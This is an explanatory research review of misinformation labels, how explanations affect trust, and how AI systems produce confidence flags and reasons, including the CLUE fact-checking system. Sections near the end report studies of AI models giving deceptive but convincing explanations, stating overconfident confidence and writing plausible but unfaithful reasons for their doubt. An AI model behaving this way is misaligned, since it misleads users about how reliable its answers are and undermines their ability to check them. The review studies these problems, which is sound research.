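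People who saw the bare label believed the false items slightly less when the system was described as reliable, but people who saw a chart did not. They may have judged the items by the factors in the chart, in which case the explanation made them depend less on the system. That could be useful when a system makes mistakes, but the researchers changed only the description and never let participants see the system fail.

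An accuracy figure alone may be less effective. Seo, Xiong and Lee also tested a machine label with a claimed accuracy of 97%. Seo reports that it did not significantly improve discernment compared with no label.

A link lets readers check a reason, and Community Notes contributors seem to value links highly. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* covers 41,128 notes written between October 2022 and June 2023. The odds that a rater called a note helpful were 2.33 times higher if it included a link, by far the strongest association in the analysis. Notes that linked to highly biased sites were about 10% less likely to be rated helpful than notes that linked to sites with little bias, though the bias of the source made no significant difference for posts about politics. Links to professional fact-checkers had the strongest association with helpful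 ratings of any type of source, even though many people see Community Notes as an alternative to professional fact-checking.

But people who write careful notes are also more likely to include links, so the links may not explain the whole effect. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) tested links in an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Participants saw false Facebook posts about COVID-19, some with a short comment from another user correcting the claim. For some participants, the comment included a link to a news organisation's fact-check, with a preview of its title and source. Adding the link made no significant difference to belief in the posts (p = 0.10) or willingness to share them (p = 0.45).

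The comments themselves had little effect, particularly in Britain, where few participants believed the posts to begin with. Participants also couldn't click on the links, so the experiment tested only whether seeing that a source exists helps. Altay and colleagues did not measure trust in the correction. A visible link might increase that trust without changing belief in the post, as giving a reason sometimes did in the experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues.

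Reasons can also contradict each other. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, asked 213 people to judge claims about COVID-19 using reasons written by the language model GPT-4o. Each reason was about either the claim's wording, such as emotional language, or the speaker, such as a politician's record of false statements. Each reason indicated whether the claim was likely to be true, but participants saw no separate verdict.

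| Reasons shown | Correct judgements | Rated usefulness (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | not asked |
| Wording only | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Speaker only | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6% | 4.84 |

Two reasons that agreed helped more than one, but two that conflicted were not significantly better than none. In a second experiment, which had 231 participants and included some political claims, people who read conflicting reasons were right only 22% to 35% of the time, compared with about half the time for people who saw no reasons. The researchers did not test this difference. When reasons agree, they effectively give participants a verdict, so some of the benefit may have come from participants simply following it.

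The charts in the experiments by Seo and colleagues may have failed to improve discernment because they mixed high and low scores in a similar way. This explains the loss of trust less convincingly, because participants in Gong and colleagues' experiment found conflicting reasons more useful than a single reason. Perhaps seeing both sides seems fair even when it doesn't help. But Gong and colleagues did not measure trust, and they had no bare label for comparison.

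### How much detail to give

Epstein and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Kizilcec, from outside misinformation research, on software that graded people's work. Explaining the grading procedure tended to raise trust, but adding the details of the calculation lowered it. The loss of trust was associated with results that people hadn't expected. Perhaps the details gave people with disappointing grades more to disagree with.

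Something similar could have happened with the AI labels. A reader who respects a source and sees a chart rating it 1 out of 5 has something specific to dispute. With a bare label, she could have assumed that the system had a good reason. This would explain why charts lowered trust. But Kizilcec's result also suggests that a process reason should raise trust, and Epstein and colleagues found no such gain, perhaps because everyone who saw labels had already read about the process.

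Explanations can also draw attention to things people dislike. Epstein and colleagues cite research by Rader, Cotter and Cho in which explanations of Facebook's news feed made people more aware of how it worked, but could make them think it less accurate and less fair. If people learn something unwelcome about a system, lower trust may be a reasonable response.

Detail seems more useful when correcting the claim itself. According to Epstein and colleagues, a 2017 meta-analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues found that detailed corrections were more effective than less detailed ones. The proposed explanation is that a correction has to give people an alternative account to replace the false one, which even a short statement like "The polls close at 8 p.m." does.

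A meta-analysis compares corrections from different experiments, and those corrections may differ in more than their level of detail. An experiment by Martel, Mosleh and Rand found that a correction's style made very little difference, including whether its explanation was simple or deep. Ratings of community notes suggest that people don't mind length if the text is easy to read. In *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, longer notes were slightly more likely to be rated helpful, while notes in more complex language were less likely.

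### Reasons with nothing in them

Readers might also trust an explained label more simply because it appears to give a reason. Suppose a label read, "False information. We labelled this post because it contains a false claim." The second sentence only repeats the first, but a hurried reader might still find the label more convincing.

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz tested empty reasons in a 1978 study of how people respond to requests. According to Epstein and colleagues' summary, an empty reason worked as well as a relevant one when little was at stake, but the quality of the reason mattered when the stakes were somewhat higher. Langer and colleagues thought that people considered a request more carefully when it was more burdensome. Epstein and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Lai and Tan in which even nonsensical explanations made people more likely to accept an algorithm's recommendations.

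Empty reasons evidently don't always increase trust, even in a low-stakes task like rating headlines in an online survey, where they ought to work well. The made-up scores in the 2024 experiments carried no real information, and they reduced trust. The explanation tested by Epstein and colleagues told participants little they hadn't already read, and it had no clear effect on trust. Empty reasons may work only when people skim them, and people tend to look more closely at a chart with three bars than at a short phrase.

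These comparisons can't show how much of the gain in the experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues came from what the notes said. To find out, researchers would need to show some participants real notes and others notes of the same length with no useful content. If participants trusted both equally, a platform could not treat higher trust as a sign that readers had understood the reason. This would matter even more for mistaken labels, because an empty reason is as easy to attach to a wrong verdict as to a right one.

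### Whether item reasons earn more trust than process reasons

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see either an item reason or a process reason on the same posts, so the results in the main table can only suggest that item reasons raise trust and process reasons don't. The item reasons that raised trust also came from people, usually with links, whereas the process reason described an AI system. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of music recommendations by Kulesza and colleagues, in which users preferred explanations based on concrete features to explanations of the algorithm's procedure, but choosing a song is a different task from deciding whether a claim is true.

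The charts show that a reason can be about the item and still not raise trust. A content score of 2 out of 5 refers to a particular post, but a reader can't tell what produced it or check whether it is right. She can check the closing time in the earlier example. Whether a reader can check a reason probably matters more than whether the reason describes the item or the process, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

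A process reason could pass the same test if it gave readers something to verify, such as a public record of the system's past mistakes. Seo and colleagues' descriptions of reliability had a large effect on trust even though participants could not confirm them. With a published record, people could at least check whether their trust was justified.

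## Whether readers can tell correct flags from mistaken ones

Almost every flag in the experiments described so far was correct, but real labelling systems miss some false posts and flag some true ones. Most of the research on these mistakes uses bare labels, though a few experiments test the effect of giving a reason for a wrong verdict.

### What people infer from a missing flag

A reader can reasonably believe a headline more because it has no flag. Suppose she sees 100 headlines and expects half of them to be false. She thinks fact-checkers have checked half of all headlines and never make mistakes. She would expect them to flag 25 of the 50 false headlines, leaving 75 headlines unflagged. Fifty of those 75 are true, so an unflagged headline has a 67% chance of being true, up from 50%. If she thinks fact-checkers have checked only a tenth of headlines, the chance rises only to 53%.

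Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, built a model of this reasoning. It has three ingredients: the reader's prior belief that the headline is true (p), the chance that somebody has checked it (c), and the chance that a check gives the wrong answer (e). Bayes' rule then gives

P(true | no flag) = p(1 − ce) / [p(1 − ce) + (1 − p)(1 − c(1 − e))]

This is higher than p as long as checks are right more often than wrong. In the model, fact-checkers can prevent this increase by marking the true headlines they have checked as well as the false ones. A headline with no mark is then one that nobody has checked, so the reader has no reason to believe it more.

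Pennycook and colleagues tested the first prediction on 5,271 Americans, who rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Half the participants saw no flags. The others saw the bare label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of flagged false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. It raised the average rating of unflagged false headlines from 0.220 to 0.229, and that of true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542. These changes are tiny, but the effect on unflagged headlines was about a third as large as the effect on flagged ones.

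A second experiment used a much more noticeable red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw the stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines. Another group saw those stamps as well as a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of 16 true headlines.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
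| False, without stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, with stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, without stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed the implied truth effect, so people also became less willing to share unstamped true headlines. Answers to a follow-up question fit the model. When there were only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% of participants thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% when there were also "TRUE" stamps. The instructions had told participants that a headline without a stamp might be unchecked.

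Pennycook and colleagues estimate that flags would increase average belief in false headlines if fewer than a third of those headlines carried one. If a flag lowers belief by a and its absence raises belief by b, the two effects cancel out when the share of false headlines flagged is b/(a + b). This break-even share is about 26% for belief in the first experiment and 32% for sharing in the second. Real platforms may well flag a smaller share. However, participants in the second experiment had read that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines. A missing flag should have less effect on people who assume that hardly anything gets checked, as in the example above, and this would lower the break-even share.

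### Whether the implied truth effect replicates

The evidence from other experiments is mixed. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) put a "Disputed" or "Rated false" tag on four of six false headlines in an experiment with 2,994 Americans. Belief in the two untagged headlines rose by 0.02 and 0.04 on a four-point scale, and neither change was statistically significant. But the effect Pennycook and colleagues found was about 0.03 on the same scale, and Clayton and colleagues say their experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size, so their result is compatible with either an implied truth effect or none.

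Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that labelling some headlines "false" or "generated by artificial intelligence" did not significantly change ratings of unlabelled ones. By contrast, Drolsbach and colleagues found that people became less suspicious of unlabelled posts when every misleading post had a label. Inconspicuous labels probably have a small effect on how people judge unlabelled items, and the effect may depend on how thorough people think the labelling is.

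A reason might reduce the harm from missing flags in the common case where a false claim is labelled in one place but not in another. *When forewarned is not forearmed* describes two studies of repeated claims of this kind. People believed the claim more after seeing a simple tag than after seeing one with explanatory details. That makes sense, because someone who has read that the polls close at 8 p.m. can recognise the claim that they close at 5 p.m. as false wherever she next sees it, while someone who saw only the word "false" has to remember which post it was on.

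### Labels on AI-made images

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, studied missing and wrong labels in the same experiment. In April 2025 they showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts, each with an image, and asked whether the claim in each post was true. Half the images were AI-generated and half were human-made, and half of each kind illustrated true claims. One group saw no labels, and another saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI-made image. For a third group, the label was missing from four of the twelve AI-made images and wrongly added to four of the twelve human-made ones.

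Labelled posts were as likely to be true as false, so the labels didn't indicate whether a claim was true, but they still affected participants' judgments. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI-made images when the images were labelled, and 82.1% when they weren't. But labels also made them less likely to believe true claims with AI-made images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with d′ falling from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them (p = 0.046).

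The increased belief in false claims with human-made images looks like an implied truth effect, even though the labels did not indicate whether claims were true. This is worrying because a genuine photograph with a misleading caption is an old and easy way to deceive people, and even a perfectly accurate detector of AI-made images would not catch it.

People still followed labels when the labels were wrong. They believed false claims with AI-made images more often in the group where some of those images were missing their labels.

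Participants also couldn't tell whether the labels were reliable. Afterwards, 72.0% of the group with wrong labels thought that some AI-made images had lacked a label, compared with 67.3% of the group whose labels were all correct. Similarly, 52.8% and 48.9% thought that some human-made images had been labelled by mistake. The questions were suggestive, which probably raised all four figures but wouldn't explain why the two groups answered so similarly. People were generally suspicious of the labels, largely regardless of whether the labels were right.

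In the focus groups that preceded the experiment, many participants said they would lose confidence in the labels if they noticed mistakes. The experiment suggests that they would often miss the mistakes and might lose confidence in correct labels.

### Flags on true information

A bare flag looks the same whether it is correct or mistaken. Someone who sees one on a true headline can weigh only how plausible the headline seems and how often she thinks the labeller is right. Unless she knows something about the subject, she should therefore believe a mistaken flag as readily as a correct one.

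Most people have some ability to judge news for themselves. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, which is a large difference. But they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A mistaken flag on true news therefore adds to people's existing tendency to doubt true news too much.

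To measure the effect of mistaken labels, Altay and Gilardi showed about 2,000 Americans sixteen headlines, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. In one group, half of the human-written headlines carried a label attributing them to AI. This mistaken label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 0.18 points on a six-point scale, compared with the group that saw no labels. The correct label lowered ratings of the ChatGPT headlines by nearly the same amount, 0.17 points. Both effects applied to true headlines as well as false ones.

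These labels described who wrote a headline. A wrong "false" label could do more damage, since correct "false" labels in the same experiment lowered ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study by Hameleers and Marquart, who found that malicious misinformation labels can make authentic content less credible.

A mistaken warning can make people believe accurate information less, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. In an American experiment from 2017, 434 people watched a four-minute video of speeches in Congress and then read a news article about it. Some of them read an entirely accurate article, and half of this group then saw a warning that parts of it were inaccurate. The warning made the article seem less credible. It also lowered their scores on nine questions about the video by 8.4 percentage points (p = 0.02). On eleven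 other questions, the drop was 4.9 points and not statistically significant.

These people had seen the speeches a few minutes earlier, so they had unusually good reason to reject the warning, but many began to doubt what they remembered. They chose "none of the answers are correct" for about 15% of questions, compared with 7% among people who read the same article without a warning.

A warning that doesn't identify any particular item can have a similar effect. Clayton and colleagues showed some participants general advice on spotting false news, modelled on a message Facebook had placed at the top of users' feeds. The advice lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale and in true headlines by 0.12, so it made people more suspicious but no better at telling true from false.

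The loss of belief in true headlines did not occur among participants who also saw "Rated false" tags on particular headlines. Perhaps the tags showed them which headlines to doubt. But the tags were always correct, and a mistaken tag on a true headline would have been just as effective at making participants doubt it.

### Whether a reason exposes a mistaken flag

Giving a reason could help readers catch a mistaken flag, because a bad argument is easier to dispute than a bare label. The reason could also make the mistaken flag more convincing.

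In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation* (2024), Danry and colleagues had 1,192 people judge news headlines with the help of an AI system that classified each one as true or false, with or without a reason. When the system was wrong, people believed false headlines more, and true headlines less, if it gave a reason than if it gave only the verdict. The deceptive reasons were also more persuasive than honest ones. People who trusted AI less, or who did better on a test of reflective thinking, were not reliably protected.

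Participants did resist explanations that didn't logically support the verdict, finding them less credible and less persuasive. Readers can notice this flaw without knowing anything about the subject. If a label said that the polls can't close at 5 p.m. because the county has a new election director, a voter could see that the new director has no bearing on the closing time. But if the label gave a false closing time as its reason, that reason would still logically support the verdict, and she would have to check another source to find the mistake.

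Checking an explanation against other sources helps, but it takes time. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si and colleagues asked 80 people to check claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from a search system. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. People who read the explanations were faster, but they tended to accept the explanation when it was wrong. The researchers then had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. This reduced overreliance, but people who read both arguments did not do significantly better than those who read the search passages.

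Conflicting reasons also helped participants little in the experiments by Gong and colleagues, and participants' comments suggest why. Some examined both reasons critically and wanted more evidence, while others accepted whichever one matched what they already believed. Readers can infer from a disagreement that at least one reason is wrong, but they still have to find out which.

A system can also do harm even when it identifies most false headlines correctly. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines correctly, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false,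 and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure. DeVerna and colleagues didn't test the verdicts without the accompanying text, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdicts.

The last two of these 2024 studies used 2023 versions of ChatGPT, which made many mistakes that current models would avoid. Better models should produce fewer mistaken flags, but readers won't necessarily get better at catching those that remain. A more capable model can probably write a more convincing reason for a wrong verdict, and readers who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

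### What a reason must allow the reader to do

For readers to trust correct flags more than mistaken ones, the reason must give them a way to tell the two apart. Suppose the county has moved its poll closing time to 5 p.m., as the post says, but a fact-checker working from an old page flags the post as false. A process reason, such as "Independent fact-checkers review posts on this platform", would be true whether the flag was correct or mistaken, so it can't help the voter judge this flag, though it can help her decide how far to trust the labels in general.

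The item reason "The county election office lists a closing time of 8 p.m." gives her something to check. If she calls the office, she will discover the mistake. If she doesn't, the reason may make her trust the mistaken flag more, because a specific time and a named office sound more authoritative than the word "false".

Most readers probably won't phone someone to check a flag, since few people even clicked on Twitter's redesigned labels and a call takes more effort. Gong and colleagues cite research by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that people weigh the effort of understanding an explanation against what they expect to gain from it. This favours reasons that readers can test with little effort. For example, a label could quote the relevant sentence from a county's page, with its date and a link. A voter might then notice that the page was two years old without leaving the post.

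The studies support parts of this argument. Danry and colleagues' results suggest that people use a test when it takes almost no effort, since they discounted reasons that didn't support the verdict. Si and colleagues' results suggest that access to source material protects people from being misled by a wrong explanation, at least when they have been asked to check claims. Neither study shows that people scrolling through a feed would open a source and change their minds about a mistaken flag.

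Explaining more clearly what a label means can also prevent some errors, even if it gives readers nothing to test. In a second experiment with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi explained the label "AI-generated" in different ways. When they said that AI had only polished a journalist's text or written a first draft from a journalist's sources, the label no longer had a significant effect on ratings. When they said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did with no explanation, so people had evidently been assuming the most extreme meaning. Like a process reason, the explanation was the same for every headline. It helped because readers had misunderstood the label, but it wouldn't have helped them notice a label on the wrong headline.

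## How an AI system produces a flag on its own answer and a reason for it

An AI system usually has no better source to check its own answer against, so it estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong and shows a flag when that estimate is high enough. If the flag also gives a reason, a language model has to write it, usually in a separate step. Either step can fail on its own. The system can attach an irrelevant reason to a well-founded flag, or accurately explain its doubts about an answer that is right.

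### Answer probabilities and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. When the answer must be one of a few options, a system can compare their probabilities directly.

Suppose a chatbot has found two web pages about polling hours in the county. It has to decide whether they support the claim that the polls close at 5 p.m., refute it or leave it open, and it gives these options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Entropy summarises the spread in one number:

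u = −Σ P log P

The sum runs over the options. With natural logarithms the unit is called a nat, and the example gives

u = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally probable. For three options, the maximum is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The chatbot in the example is therefore quite uncertain, even though its top option is twice as probable as the next. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy would be only 0.39 nats.

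Computing the entropy takes a single run of the model, but entropy measures how the model divides its probability among possible answers, not whether its answer is right. A chatbot that has read only an out-of-date page may give 5 p.m. a probability of 0.99, and its entropy will be close to zero. Longer answers cause a different problem because they can be worded in several ways. "5 p.m." and "five o'clock" mean the same thing but split the probability, which raises the entropy. Companies that sell access to their models also often withhold the probabilities, so outsiders can't use this method.

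Models that reason at length before answering cause a further difficulty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a model typically settles on an answer while reasoning, so the probability it assigns to that answer when writing it down is close to 1, whatever doubts came earlier. These probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.36, or 36 percentage points. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

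Yet the same probabilities were better than the other six methods at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. A developer could still base a flag on probabilities like these by testing the system to find the level below which its answers are often wrong, but couldn't show the probabilities to the reader as percentages.

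### Agreement across repeated samples

A system can also ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness, and count the answers. If 60 of 100 attempts give 5 p.m., the system's confidence in that answer is 60%. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used agreement between answers mainly to choose better ones, but found that it also gave useful estimates of uncertainty.

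A hundred attempts take about a hundred times as much computing as one, but five or ten were enough for most of the gain in accuracy. With only five attempts, though, the confidence can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

Agreement also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If its only source is the old page, all 100 attempts may give the same wrong closing time. And agreement doesn't necessarily fall sharply when a question has no answer. In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a small model on questions about a passage of text. Agreement averaged 36% on answerable questions and 23% on unanswerable ones.

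### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model to give its confidence as a number. This works with any model and adds almost no computation. But the number is just more generated text, and training may have taught the model to write a high number whether or not the answer is right.

Small models are bad at stating how confident they should be. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and that entropy separates their right answers from their wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence does. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probabilities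 that the same models gave their answers, so the probabilities reflected doubt that the models did not state.

Larger models can do much better. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Some questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They graded the models with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that the answer is right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average.

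Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), who had a minute per question and access to the internet. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so these rankings partly reflect which models knew more. But Claude Opus 4.6 was if anything underconfident on all four kinds of question, so overconfidence isn't inevitable.

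Newer models still vary widely. The table combines three sets of results from October and November 2026. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the person who wrote a text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked them to judge whether text contained made-up content. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked a model to predict which open geometry problems it could settle.

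| Task | Model | Average stated confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an author | Claude Fable 5.2 | −9.5 points |
| Naming an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | +3.0 points |
| Naming an author | Gemini 4 Carbon | +6.3 points |
| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about +38 points |
| Judging made-up content | GPT-6 Sol | +16 points |
| Judging made-up content | GPT-6 Luna | +18 points |
| Settling open problems | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | +51 points |

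The last figure probably exaggerates the model's usual overconfidence. The model chose the 100 problems itself, picking ones it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. Still, it predicted that it would settle 62% of them and settled only 10%.

Overconfidence seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the model. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, differences between datasets accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and differences between models for only 15%. A developer who checks a chatbot's calibration on trivia therefore can't assume it will be the same on questions about polling hours.

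A model's average confidence can also roughly match its accuracy without indicating which answers are wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on the narrow task of guessing a writer's age. Confidence was slightly higher on right answers for Claude Fable 5 (a correlation of 0.12), unrelated to correctness for GPT-5.6 Sol, and slightly higher on wrong answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14). Flagging Gemini's answers based on its stated confidence would have been worse than flagging them at random.

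### How a threshold trades missed errors against false flags

To turn a confidence level into a flag, the system needs a threshold. If it flags every answer below 25% confidence, it will miss the wrong answers above that level and wrongly flag the right ones below it. With a higher threshold, it catches more errors but also flags more right answers.

The authorship results show how this works with current models. The table gives the outcome per 1,000 answers, calculated from the published percentages.

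| Model | Right answers | Missed errors, 25% threshold | False flags, 25% threshold | Missed errors, 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 270 | 34 | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 109 | 76 | 25 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 167 | 135 | 15 | 31 |

With the lower threshold, 87% of Claude Fable 5.2's unflagged answers are right, compared with about 53% of Gemini 4 Carbon's. A missing flag is therefore much stronger evidence that an answer is right when the answer comes from Claude Fable 5.2, but a reader couldn't know that. Raising the threshold to 80% removes most of the missed errors for all three models, but it also flags more right answers. The task was very hard, and even with the lower threshold Claude Fable 5.2 would have flagged three quarters of its answers.

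The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose failing to flag a wrong closing time, which may keep the voter from voting, is nine times as bad as flagging a correct one, which leads her to make an unnecessary phone call. If c is the chance that the answer is wrong, flagging it is worthwhile when 9c is greater than 1 − c, or when c is above 10%. The chatbot should then flag any answer in which its confidence is below 90%, provided that its confidence is well calibrated.

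Choosing a better threshold doesn't help if the measure barely separates right answers from wrong ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions whose evidence was buried in other material. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 had a confidence of 80 or more out of 100, so a system that flagged everything below 80 would have missed 72% of them. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on people's own devices stated an average confidence of 98.8%, but its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, so no threshold would have produced a useful flag.

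A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low, and this involves the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 therefore gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it writes.

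### Why the stated reason may not be the real one

Suppose the chatbot's entropy of 0.90 triggers a flag, and the system asks the model, "Why are you unsure?" The model writes text that is likely to follow such a question, and it has learned from human writing what reasons for doubt look like. But nothing in the process makes it work out what caused the 0.90, and including the number in the question wouldn't reveal the cause.

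The model might explain its flag by writing that polling hours vary from county to county. That is true and sounds sensible, but it would suit almost any question about polling hours. If the doubt actually arose because one page lists 5 p.m. and the other 8 p.m., the reason is unfaithful, and it leaves out the conflict, which is the one thing the voter could use. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility and warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in a model or hide how it fails.

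Even a plain hedge may not match the model's uncertainty. If a model is equally likely to give two contradictory answers, it ought to hedge whichever one it gives. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) found in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* that the models of the time did this poorly, sometimes hedging too little and sometimes too much.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity that predict whether a model's answer is right, and for patterns that determine the confidence it states. It found both, but they were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity, which would be 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.04. The models therefore contained a fairly good estimate of their own accuracy but made little use of it when stating a percentage. When the researchers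 read the internal estimate and steered the stated confidence to match it, calibration improved four- to sevenfold. This method doesn't supply a reason for the model's doubt. If a model's stated confidence draws so little on its internal estimate, there is little basis for assuming that its stated reason draws on it.

### How CLUE builds a reason from conflicting evidence

One way to get a more faithful reason is to find the source of the doubt first and then make the model write about it. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, built a system called CLUE that tries to do this, and published the final version in 2026. It handles a claim and two or three pieces of evidence, in four steps:

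1. **Score the uncertainty.** The model reads the claim and the evidence and gives probabilities to three verdicts: supports, refutes and neutral. CLUE calculates their entropy, exactly as in the example above.
2. **Extract pairs of text spans.** Inside the model, components called attention heads control how much it draws on one word while processing another. CLUE takes the head in the final layer that matters most to the verdict and looks for words in two different texts that it links strongly. Each cluster of linked words yields a pair of short spans and a score for its importance.
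3. **Label the pairs.** A second language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, marks the two spans in each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. **Generate the explanation.** The original model receives the three most important pairs with their labels. It states its verdict and then explains how the pairs affect its confidence.

CLUE might extract "5 p.m." from one of the two pages about polling hours and "8 p.m." from the other, and label them as disagreeing. The model could then write that it is unsure because the pages list different closing times. Sun and colleagues also tested a version with "steering", which reduces the model's attention to everything outside the chosen spans while it writes.

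CLUE chooses spans that matter to the verdict but doesn't check whether removing them would lower the entropy, so they may not explain the uncertainty. The labels also come from GPT-4o, so when it identifies a conflict that the original model didn't, the explanation may describe GPT-4o's reading of the evidence. However, replacing GPT-4o with the original model made the explanations slightly less faithful.

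Sun and colleagues checked 150 pairs by hand and found that GPT-4o had labelled 86% of them correctly. In 35 pairs, at least one span was incomplete or too vague to mean much, such as "D" where the text said "vitamin D". Of the 21 wrong labels, 13 appeared in the final explanations.

### Testing whether the reason is faithful

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's uncertainty, so Sun and colleagues used an indirect test. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the claim or the evidence and ran the system again. If the entropy changed a lot, the new word had evidently affected the model's uncertainty, so a faithful explanation should mention it. The explanation didn't need to mention a word that barely changed the entropy.

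They took 600 examples from each of two fact-checking datasets and made 12 such insertions in every example, which gave 7,200 cases per model on each dataset. Then they calculated the correlation between the size of the change in entropy and whether the explanation mentioned the word. A positive correlation means that explanations tended to mention the words that had a larger effect on entropy. They compared the results with those from plain prompting, which asked the model to find the agreements and conflicts behind its uncertainty and explain them.

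| Data and model | Plain prompting | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, Qwen | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer, OLMo | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer, Gemma | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID, Qwen | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID, OLMo | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID, Gemma | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

Plain prompting scored below zero in all six settings, so its explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that made little difference. CLUE scored above zero in all six, though only barely on HealthVer, which contains health claims. This consistency suggests that supplying the spans helps.

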